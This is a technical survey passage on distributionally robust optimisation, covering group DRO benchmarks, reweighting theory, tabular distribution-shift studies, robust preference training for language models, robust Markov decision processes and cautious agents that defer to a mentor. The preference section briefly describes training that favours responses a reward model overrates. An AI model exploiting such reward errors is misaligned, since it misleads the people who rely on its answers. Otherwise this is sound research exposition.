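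- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually go with contradiction, and only 1,521 pairs combine such a word with implication.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group in the test data.

| Training | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
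| | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. The paper's figures show a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds, although its text reports no improvement in general.

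The CelebA result arose because both networks had learned to classify essentially every training photograph correctly, including those of blond men, so the loss was close to zero in every group. Any mixture of these losses was also near zero, which left the worst-case objective with almost nothing to improve. The networks failed on new photographs of blond men because fitting the few in the training data did not enable them to recognise others.

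A strong penalty or early stopping prevents a network from fitting every training example, so the training objective determines which errors remain. With a penalty a thousand times the usual strength on CelebA, ERM correctly classified only 40.4% of its worst group in training, while group DRO correctly classified 93.4%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of this advantage carried over to new photographs.

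Comparing the two methods under early stopping exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because stopping early made ERM worse on CelebA than it had been before. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned each method separately, and added a third that gives every group the same total weight throughout training. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | ERM | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
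| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal weights accounted for most of the gain on the two image tasks but did slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI. With convex losses, some fixed set of weights always leads to the DRO solution, though finding those weights means solving the DRO problem first. With non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two cases in which a compromise keeps both losses at or below 0.6, but every weighted average of the losses is lowest at one of two extremes, where one case has a loss of 1.0.

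Group DRO lowered average accuracy by one to four points in this comparison. The Waterbirds result also depended on a favourable validation set, in which half of each kind of bird appeared on each background. A validation set drawn from the training data would have contained very few waterbirds on land, making it harder to choose a good model.

Even with a strong penalty, accuracy drops more from training to test for small groups than for large ones. On Waterbirds it fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To offset this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. The added term inflates the loss most for small groups, so the algorithm fits them more closely. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group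 accuracy rose by only about a point.

### When reweighting makes no difference

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a much broader version of this explanation. Its theorems cover any method that assigns a weight to each training case and repeatedly takes steps to reduce the weighted loss, whether the weights stay fixed or change between steps. This includes ERM, fixed weights and group DRO.

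The simplest theorem concerns a linear model with more parameters than training cases, trained with squared loss on linearly independent inputs. If the training loss goes to zero, the final parameters do not depend on how the cases are weighted. Suppose there are three parameters and two cases. Each training step moves the parameters by some multiple of the first input plus some multiple of the second, so they stay in one plane. The parameters that give zero loss on both cases form a line, which crosses the plane at a single point. The weights affect the route the parameters take, but every method that fits both cases ends at that point.

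When a linear classifier is trained with the usual logistic loss, its parameters grow without limit. Their direction converges to the one that gives the widest margin between the classes, however the training examples are weighted.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result for squared loss to neural networks under stronger assumptions. The network must be fully connected and very wide, with its last layer starting at zero. The learning rate must be small, the weight on each case must settle at a positive value, and training must continue indefinitely. As the network gets wider, the difference between its predictions and those of an ERM network with the same starting point shrinks to zero. Zhai and colleagues could not prove this for classification without regularisation, because the growing parameters break the approximation the proof relies on.

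If a penalty on the parameters is mild enough that the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most a multiple of √ε, again for squared loss and very wide networks. Zhai and colleagues conclude that regularisation helps only when it is strong enough to lower training performance significantly, and they say this explains the successes of Sagawa and colleagues.

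On CelebA, group DRO failed when it fitted the training data perfectly, and succeeded when its average training accuracy fell to 95.0% with a strong penalty or 87.5% with early stopping. The Waterbirds results fit this pattern less well. With standard regularisation, group DRO and ERM both got every training image right, but their accuracy on the worst test group differed by 17 points. With the strong penalty, group DRO still got 99.1% of the training images right, yet it beat unpenalised ERM by nearly 25 points on that group.

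These results do not contradict the theorems, which concern loss rather than accuracy. A network with a strong penalty can get nearly every case right with low confidence, so its loss remains substantial. The bound is also loose, since a training loss of 0.01 allows predictions to differ by a multiple of 0.1. The Waterbirds networks were also neither fully connected nor trained indefinitely. The theorems give good reason to expect little from reweighting once a large network's training loss is nearly zero, but high training accuracy alone does not show that group DRO has had no effect.

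Zhai and colleagues also suggest that, if the final model depends on the training cases and the starting point but not on the weights, a developer can collect more data or start from a network pretrained on a large dataset. Another option is to change the loss so that small groups get a wider margin.

### Missing and mistaken groups

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on CelebA with mildly mislabelled groups. They replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it was trained with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is a good stand-in for gender in photographs of celebrities, so accuracy would probably have been lower with a less closely related attribute.

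Leaving out a group can be more harmful. Suppose a population has three equally large groups and the designer knows only the first two. One model has losses of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 on the three groups, and another has losses of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. ERM selects the first model, but group DRO on the known groups selects the second, which more than quadruples the loss of the omitted group. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any population with at least two groups has one whose omission either leaves ERM as a best solution to the incomplete problem or allows a best solution that gives the omitted group a higher loss than ERM does. This result is general but weak, and it does not show that omitting a group usually harms it.

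In their experiments on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, group DRO with incomplete groups still did better than ERM. They trained with either race or gender known and measured accuracy on every combination of the two. ERM scored 41.7% on the worst combination, while group DRO scored 69.6% with race known and 70.0% with gender known. Each combination lies inside a known group, so its errors still count towards that group's loss. But a method that retrains only the last layer, with the diagnoses balanced, scored about 71%. Much of group DRO's gain may therefore have come from balancing the labels, with little from knowing race or gender.

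Some methods avoid group labels in training by guessing which cases need extra attention. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary model, gives extra weight to the cases it got wrong, and trains again. Its developers reported a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA, but they used group labels to choose the settings and decide when to stop. When Gourabathina and colleagues ran it without those labels, it reached 48.3%, below the 57.6% they got from ERM. Their own method looks for directions in the network's internal features along which its errors concentrate, and corrects the output only along those directions. It reached 82.8% on CelebA without group labels, but it depends on the vulnerable group appearing as low-confidence errors in the data used for the correction.

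Labels are less useful when a group is tiny. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) mostly used datasets with only eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. They applied group DRO to networks that had already learned to rely on a misleading clue. With correct labels, it raised worst-group accuracy in eight of nine settings. On slides of breast-cancer tissue that differed in colour between two hospitals, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.2% to 53.9% in one setting and from 42.1% to 75.6% in another. But on two versions of the blond-hair task, the gains were 1.2 and 2.4 points, or about two and four more correct photographs in a group of 165. In one version of a smile-detection task with a watermark as the misleading clue, accuracy fell from 7.3% to 4.8%. Choosing a good model was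 largely luck, because a group with two validation images can only score 0%, 50% or 100%.

Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering heatmaps showing which parts of each image influenced the network. They could not get usable labels in four of the nine settings, including both versions of the blond-hair task. The most consistent method in their study, which comes from earlier work by Bender and others, needs no group labels. It generates altered images, which an expert then labels. In the experiments the expert was a model trained on balanced data, so the method had information that group DRO lacked.

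### When a group changes from within

Group DRO allows the proportions of the groups to change but assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tested this assumption on CelebA using training data in which the blond men had no glasses and test data in which they did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data.

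Their remedy adds a Wasserstein set around each group. Before each update, the algorithm shifts the network's internal representation of a case in the direction that raises the loss, up to a fixed distance, and keeps the label unchanged. It then updates the group weights and the model as in group DRO. With a distance of zero, the method is ordinary group DRO. These are the worst-group accuracies:

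| Change in the smallest group | Group DRO, original data | Group DRO, after the change | New method, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: glasses added | 89.3% | 59.8% | 72.1% |
| Coloured digits: rotated by 90° | 73.1% | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds: seabirds in place of waterfowl | 94.1% | 91.7% | 93.7% |

The original Waterbirds figure comes from a version with corrected labels. Three species of land bird had been labelled as waterbirds, and the task looked easier after these errors were corrected.

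The new method recovered less than half of the accuracy lost on CelebA. It can protect only against changes that resemble small movements in the features the network has learned. The size of the movement it allows shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so a group four times as large gets half the distance. This rule makes sense for sampling error, but not for changes such as people starting to wear glasses, which are no less likely in a large group than in a small one.

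In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) combine the same two kinds of protection, but perturb the inputs themselves. They predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with six groups defined by race and income. Every level of education was equally common in the training data, while the test data had the natural mix. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy averaged 8% for ERM, 3% for Wasserstein DRO without groups, 56% for group DRO and 61% for the combined method. Most of the improvement over ERM therefore came from knowing the groups. The combined method's five-point gain over group DRO is uncertain, because the standard deviations were about four points for group DRO and six for the combined method. The gap was wider when they varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from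 10% to 90%. Group DRO then scored about 40–45% and the combined method 60–63%. Those figures use the best-performing setting of the combined method's extra parameter, which a developer would have to choose before seeing the shift.

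## Robust training tested on real shifts and on human preferences

Researchers created most of the shifts in the group DRO experiments themselves, by pasting birds onto backgrounds or adding glasses to the test photographs. A harder test is to compare DRO with equally tuned ordinary training on naturally occurring shifts, such as those between hospitals, US states or years. DRO has done poorly on this test, with some exceptions.

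### Images and text

*WILDS* (2021), by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, collected naturally occurring shifts in images and text, including tumour slides from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from new cameras. Models trained the ordinary way (ERM) did much worse on the new sources than on the familiar ones, and methods designed for distribution shift, including group DRO, mostly failed to reduce the gap. On the WILDS satellite images, Cai and colleagues found that a popular method for adapting to new domains did no better than ERM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, tested many published methods under the same conditions and found hardly any improvement over well-tuned ERM.

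Wiles and colleagues (2022) were more optimistic in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They trained over 85,000 models with 19 methods and found that pretraining and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data) often gave large gains over plain ERM. Both add variety to the training data, and neither needs a worst-case objective. The best method also differed between datasets and shifts, which makes it hard for a developer to choose one without knowing what shift to expect.

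*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. It studied changes in the mix of subgroups, the kind of shift group DRO is meant for. Even for these shifts, the algorithms helped with some types but not others.

### Fifteen tasks with tables

Much of the detailed evidence comes from tabular data, such as census returns and medical records. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. In one, a model is trained on data from pupils at some schools and predicts the answers of pupils at others. They kept only tasks on which a well-tuned ordinary model's accuracy differed by a statistically significant amount between data from the training domain and data from outside it. They gave each of the 19 methods 100 tuning trials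 and chose settings by accuracy on data from the training domain, because they assumed that a developer would have no other data.

The DRO methods trained a standard neural network using chi-squared and CVaR sets, so the fairest comparison is with the same type of network trained by ERM. On the unfamiliar data, DRO scored higher than ERM on five tasks, lower on five and the same on five, but its average over all 15 was 1.7 points lower. The table shows DRO's two largest gains and three largest shortfalls against ERM, along with results for CatBoost, an ordinary method that combines many decision trees.

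| Task | What changed | Network, ERM | Network, DRO | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 61.2% | 64.7% | 69.0% |
| Low college completion rate | Type of institution | 84.5% | 86.2% | 88.5% |
| Hospital readmission | Source of admission | 61.2% | 57.8% | 61.8% |
| Repayment of home-equity loans | Estimated risk level | 53.8% | 43.1% | 58.2% |
| High blood pressure | Body-mass category | 58.3% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

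CatBoost had no protection against shift but beat DRO on all five tasks. On the task where DRO helped the network most, replacing the network with trees helped about twice as much.

Some of the ties are uninformative because plain accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is much more common than the other. In the task of predicting high blood lead in children, 8.0% of the unfamiliar children had high levels and every method scored 92.0%, the accuracy a model gets by always answering no. Something similar probably happened with the loans, where eight methods, including DRO, had the same accuracy of 43.1%.

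Group DRO did no better when the researchers used the training domains, such as regions or types of insurance, as its groups. On the nine tasks where they could run it, it beat the ERM network on one by 0.2 points, tied on three and did worse on five. The test group was not among the training groups, and a mixture of known regions may look nothing like a new region.

Gardner and colleagues also warn against judging a method by the gap between its accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. The robust methods tended to narrow this gap by doing worse on familiar data, without improving on unfamiliar data. Across all tasks and models, the two accuracies correlated at 0.81, so a developer who knows nothing about the shift would usually do better to improve accuracy on familiar data.

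### When the same inputs get different labels

The leading explanation for DRO's poor results on tabular data is that the relation between inputs and labels, P(y | x), often changes in ways that the ambiguity set does not cover. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, introduced the WhyShift benchmark to study this. They trained 22 algorithms in more than 86,000 configurations on census and traffic data, and used Cai and colleagues' method to split each drop in accuracy into a part due to a change in the inputs and a part due to a change in P(y | x).

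In 87% of the moves to a new place or year that lowered accuracy by more than 8 points, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome accounted for over half of the fall. The researchers examined seven moves in detail. The table below shows the fall in accuracy for XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, and the last column records whether DRO was competitive with the other algorithms.

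| Prediction and move | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed relation | DRO competitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | Yes |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | No |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | Yes |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | No |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | No |
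| Public insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | No |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | Yes |

The researchers created the last shift artificially by changing the proportions of younger and older people so that only the inputs changed.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the usual cause. Two people with identical entries in a table can have different incomes because of something the table leaves out. In the move to Puerto Rico, the relation changed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. Their work depends on communication, and Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking, so the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the census. This reduced the fall in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1, but it made no significant difference in a move from California to South Dakota.

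DRO can represent some changes in P(y | x), because an adversary with an f-divergence set can add weight to people whose outcome is unusual for their characteristics. But the adversary adds weight wherever the model's loss is high, whereas the real change was concentrated in certain occupations. The common Wasserstein methods that move inputs and keep their labels are no better suited to a shift in which the labels change and the inputs stay the same.

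In the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong showed that the adversary's worst case for a model trained in California did not match data from real states. His group also trained tree models on the worst-case distribution from Kullback-Leibler DRO. Accuracy improved in the worst of 50 states but dropped a lot across the states overall. That could suit someone who cares only about the worst state, but it gives up much overall accuracy to protect against a distribution that no state resembles.

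This explanation is incomplete, because the type of shift alone does not predict when DRO will work. DRO was competitive in two of the five moves where most of the fall came from the changed relation, and did poorly in the New York move, where most of it came from different inputs. With only seven moves, these exceptions could be chance.

TableShift also seems to point to a different cause. The size of the accuracy gap correlated at about 0.7 with the change in how common each label was, and had no clear connection with the change in P(y | x). The two findings can be reconciled, because Gardner and colleagues counted any change in label frequency, and a changed relation between inputs and labels usually alters those frequencies too. Many of their tasks also split people by a recorded characteristic such as body mass, which guarantees a change in the inputs. They describe this part of their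 analysis as exploratory.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) extended WhyShift to eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Changes in P(y | x) were again the most common, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Performance depended more on the type of model and how its settings were chosen than on the ambiguity set or its radius. Much of the theory of DRO concerns the set and the radius, which were the less important choices on these data.

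### What helps when something is known about the shift

DRO does better with information about where the model will be used. In the move to Puerto Rico, its accuracy improved noticeably when Liu and colleagues used Puerto Rican data to choose its settings. The tree methods improved too, so the benefit of the data was not specific to DRO. This agrees with the theory, as Li and colleagues note that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible.

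Designers can also use such information to shape the set. For shifts between age groups, Namkoong describes experiments that let the adversary change only the variables that differed most between the groups. For the move from Nebraska to Louisiana, the adversary could change the relation between insurance and selected variables, chiefly income. Accuracy varied greatly depending on which variables were selected. A narrower set is less pessimistic, but it is more likely to leave out the change that matters.

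Namkoong is more positive about DRO when the real shift can be described simply, such as a change in the mix of demographic groups. One example from his earlier work with Hashimoto and others is a service that completes users' text. If it predicts a minority's dialect badly, those users may leave, and the next round of training data will contain fewer of them. ERM can then produce even worse predictions for those who remain. DRO kept both the minority's share of users and the quality of predictions for them steady over time.

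*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) reports larger gains. On out-of-distribution data, Kullback-Leibler DRO improved on ordinary training by 36.1% and Wasserstein DRO by 24.0%. But ordinary training did better than Kullback-Leibler DRO when the training data included examples from a diffusion model, a type of generative model. The paper's own method, which uses a diffusion model to build the ambiguity set, did better still. Much of the improvement therefore came from generating plausible new cases, although the worst-case objective also helped.

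Tests can overstate how well DRO performs by giving it information that a user would lack. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses Wasserstein DRO to pick locations for an experiment whose results should apply to a different population. In a simulation, DRO performed well whenever there was a shift, but a competing method did better when there was none. The researchers point out that DRO had a structural advantage because it was given the correct value of the parameter describing the shift. They call for further tests with a wrong value, which is the more realistic case.

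Even a few labels from the new setting can be useful. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied 7,650 cases of moving a model from one US state to another. They wrote each row of a table as text, used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and trained a small network on those numbers. On the public insurance task, further training on 32 labelled people from the new state raised performance by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst cases. With 64 labelled people, using half for training and half for choosing settings worked better on two of the three tasks than using them all to choose settings. A developer who can label a few dozen cases after a trial release may gain more from them than from a wider ambiguity set, but this doesn't help where the first error is already unacceptable.

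### Robust training on human preferences

To train a language model on human preferences, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They can use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to make the preferred responses more probable relative to the rejected ones.

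Both methods normally minimise the average loss over the comparisons, so a designer can minimise the worst-case loss instead. Researchers have defined the ambiguity set over different aspects of the comparisons that might change.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic, 2025) places the ambiguity set over prompts. The adversary can make difficult kinds of prompt more common, which protects the model when users ask for different things than the annotators saw. The models were trained on the Unified-Feedback collection of comparisons and tested on two other datasets, which is a fairer test than generating the shift from the ambiguity set itself. Robust training made reward models more accurate on average than standard training did, with the clearest gains on reasoning. It also improved the language models trained with reward models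 or DPO. But the method assumes that people's preferences between two given responses stay the same, and the results on tabular data give some reason to doubt such assumptions.

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed two versions of DPO to protect against changes in preferences. One uses a Wasserstein set and the other a Kullback-Leibler set. To simulate a shift, they generated preferences from one mixture of reward functions and tested the trained models on other mixtures. Both versions did better than ordinary DPO when the mixture changed.

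Hedging over preferences can erase a majority preference. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B. With the logarithmic loss that DPO uses, ordinary training fits a 70% probability that A wins. A Kullback-Leibler adversary adds weight to the comparisons that B won, because their loss is higher. A radius of about 0.09 is enough to make the split even, and the robust optimum then treats A and B as equally good.

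| Share of users who prefer A | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, robust training |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, as in training | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The robust model does better if opinion reverses, but it never learns to prefer B, and if opinion stays the same it fails to reflect a real majority. A larger radius changes nothing, since an even split is already the worst case. If every annotator had preferred A, reweighting could not produce a vote for B, just as it could not add a vase to the coffee robot's training data.

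One method from 2026 extends the idea by placing the ambiguity set over spans of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, so the hedging applies within a response. TPO, from October 2026, covers groups, prompts and preferences together. A combined set can include shifts that a set over prompts alone would miss, but the designer still has to decide how far each part may change.

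Tests of these methods usually use a shift that resembles the ambiguity set. For example, changing the mixture of reward functions is a natural test for a method that hedges over preferences. Success on such a test is evidence that the algorithm works as intended, but weaker evidence that real users will differ from annotators in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states more generally that DRO is useful only when the training environments "expose the right variation".

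The same text notes that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour and therefore the distribution it encounters in use. A reward model learns from earlier models' responses, then scores responses from a model trained to earn high scores. Training for high scores favours responses that the reward model overrates, as in the optimiser's curse. An adversary that changes only the prompts does not represent this shift.

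None of the tests covers a change in something the reward does not measure. Suppose annotators cannot tell that a confident answer about a medicine is false, and prefer it to a hesitant answer that is true. Every comparison of this kind favours the false answer, so giving some of them more weight does not reveal the mistake. A test that relies on similar annotators, or on a reward model trained on their choices, would count the false answer as a success.

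## Planning for the worst case over many steps

The methods so far protect single predictions. An agent that acts repeatedly has a harder problem, because each action affects the situation it faces next, and small errors in predicting the consequences can compound. The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). In state s the agent picks an action a, receives a reward, and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π specifies how to act in each state. Its value V(π, P) is the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1.

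Somebody usually has to estimate P from limited data. A robust MDP replaces the estimate with a set U of possible transition probabilities and looks for the policy that solves

maximise over π: inf { V(π, P) : P in U }.

This has the same form as DRO, with rewards in place of losses. The imaginary adversary, called nature in this literature, picks the P in U that is worst for the policy. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the chance that the policy earns at least its worst-case value is no lower than the chance that U contains the true P.

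### One step of the calculation

The idea goes back to the 1970s, but *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui with the first efficient methods, both in 2005. These methods solve the robust Bellman equation,

v(s) = max over a: min over p in U(s, a): Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)],

where U(s, a) contains the possible distributions of the next state after action a in state s, and r is the reward. The ordinary Bellman equation has no minimum, because it uses a single estimate of p.

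Suppose a machine is either working or broken, and a broken machine never earns anything again. The operator can run a working machine fast or slowly. Let γ be 0.9, and let the initial guess be that a working machine is worth 10 and a broken one 0.

| Speed | Reward | Chance of breaking: estimate | Chance of breaking: range | Value using the estimate | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
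| Fast | 2 | 10% | 0–30% | 10.10 | 8.30 |
| Slow | 1 | 2% | 0–5% | 9.82 | 9.55 |

The worst-case value of running fast is 2 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) = 8.3. Running fast is the better choice under the ordinary equation, but running slow is better under the robust one, and the robust update lowers the value of a working machine from 10 to 9.55. Repeating this update brings the values closer to the solution, multiplying the largest error by at most γ each time.

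The robust value settles at 6.9 and the ordinary one at 10.5. If the estimates are right, the cautious plan of running slowly earns 8.5, about 2 less than the ordinary plan. If the fast setting really breaks the machine 30% of the time, running fast earns only 5.4.

### Worst cases that cannot happen together

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for every state and action, so it assumes that nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for any other. This assumption is called rectangularity, because a rectangle likewise contains every combination of a horizontal and a vertical position.

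Rectangularity makes the problem tractable. For a fixed policy, choosing the worst-case transition probabilities is then itself an MDP, which standard methods can solve. Without this assumption, even finding a given policy's worst-case value can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that approximating this value is also NP-hard. Chen, Yu and Haskell (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making*, rely on a similar assumption when the transition probabilities are random and their distribution is uncertain.

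The drawback of a rectangular set is that it can combine worst cases that could never occur together. Suppose a drone must deliver a parcel across a valley and return. A steady wind blows along the route, but its direction is unknown. Each leg always succeeds with a tailwind and succeeds 80% of the time against a headwind. The drone meets exactly one headwind whichever way the wind blows, so the trip succeeds 80% of the time. A rectangular set allows a headwind on both legs, which lowers the worst case to 64%. If a van could make the trip 70% of the time, the robust policy would send the van, even though the drone is more reliable in either wind. The error grows with the length of the task. Over five round trips, the drone's true chance of success is 33%, while the rectangular worst case is 11%.

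The rectangular figure is still a valid lower bound, since enlarging a set can only lower its worst case. Several kinds of set make the bound less pessimistic:

- An s-rectangular set lets nature choose separately in each state but can link the effects of different actions there. *Efficient Algorithms* reports that this typically improves performance, although the best policy may have to choose actions at random. It would not help the drone, whose two legs start in different states.
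- An r-rectangular set builds all the transition probabilities from shared factors, and nature chooses each factor separately. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that a version of the Bellman equation still works for these sets.
- A single budget can limit nature's total departure from the estimates. For the drone, it could allow one headwind but not two. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes such sets as less conservative, at the cost of a weaker performance guarantee.

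Robust policies may also fail to benefit from experience. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, but the agent does not know which. With γ at 0.9, choosing at random every time guarantees a value of 2.4, while trying one action and remembering the result guarantees 4.3. But if U also contains every intermediate case, the worst case is that both actions lead to the good state half the time, and memory is useless. More generally, if an s-rectangular set is closed and convex (it includes all mixtures of its members), some best policy needs no memory. Such a policy stays equally cautious however much reassuring evidence arrives, unless the designer uses the evidence to shrink the set.

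### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) object that earlier robust MDP methods assume approximate knowledge of the transition probabilities everywhere. Getting that knowledge would require observing every failure the policy is supposed to avoid. They propose an agent that starts with a large collection of world models, each predicting observations and rewards from the whole history of events. The agent assigns each model a degree of belief, which it updates by Bayes' rule.

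At each step, the agent selects models from most to least probable until the probabilities it assigns them add up to more than β. It scores each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of those models, then chooses the policy with the highest score. The table applies this to the coffee robot and the vase, with invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| World model | Belief | Value of going straight | Value of going round |
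|---|---|---|---|
| The vase does not matter | 85% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Breaking the vase is costly | 10% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Breaking the vase ends all reward | 5% | 0 | 0.8 |

An agent that averages over its beliefs goes straight, which has an expected value of 0.815. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.8 considers only the top model and also goes straight. With β = 0.9, it considers the top two models and goes round.

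The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose its next action. To decide, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn under them. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2 and the mentor would earn 0.9, the agent defers 5% of the time when its own worst-case value is 0.8, and 40% of the time when it is 0.1. If its worst-case value is zero, it always defers, whatever the margin.

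Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of ½, the agent learns to favour the first.

The main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause a given event E that has never happened before, such as a particular catastrophe. The designers do not need to define E, but there must be a known limit on the computation needed to recognise it.

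The proof imagines a twin of the true world model that makes the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts zero reward for ever. No evidence can count against the twin before E happens, so it keeps some of the agent's belief. If β is high enough for the agent to consider the twin, any policy that would cause E immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or, if every option is worth zero, defers to the mentor. The chance that this protection ever fails is at most

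(1 − β) / w,

where w is the agent's initial belief in the twin. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires the agent to consider models covering all but a hundred-millionth of its belief. A period of observing the mentor can increase w by ruling out other models. But it cannot change the ratio between the agent's belief in the twin and its belief in the truth, because the two make the same predictions.

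The theorems assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and the performance results also assume that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor. Cohen and Hutter point out that a collection containing every computable model would make the first assumption almost harmless, but no computer could run the resulting agent. The performance results do not establish how long the agent will take to match the mentor or stop deferring. The safety bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, but it does not rule out the mentor causing E, and it no longer applies to E once E has happened.

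### Caution learned from digits

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, built a much simpler system that can run. They trained neural networks to predict rewards on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Ten actions each named a digit and gave a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. An eleventh, which the researchers call asking for help, always gave 0.25. They then showed the system images of clothing and letters, with no indication that these were new or that the eleventh action was safe.

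The networks had different starting weights and were trained on the images in different orders. Their predictions matched on digits but could differ on which digit a shoe would count as. All of them had learned that the eleventh action gave a reward of 0.25. The algorithm repeatedly samples N networks, averages the k lowest valuations of its current policy, and adjusts the policy to improve that average. This is close to CVaR, applied to reward models instead of training cases. The most cautious version used the lowest valuation from 20 networks.

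| New images | Help chosen by ordinary policy | Help chosen by cautious policy, all images together | Help chosen by cautious policy, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | about 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | about 1% | at most 6% | 68% |

On single images of familiar digits, the cautious policy chose help less than 2% of the time, and every version was at least 96.9% accurate.

The large difference between the last two columns resembles the effect of rectangularity. The algorithm can find the worst reward models for each image when it handles the images one at a time. If it handles them together, each sampled model must apply to all of them, and a model that is pessimistic about one shoe may be optimistic about another. Here, using a separate worst case for each image produced the caution the researchers wanted.

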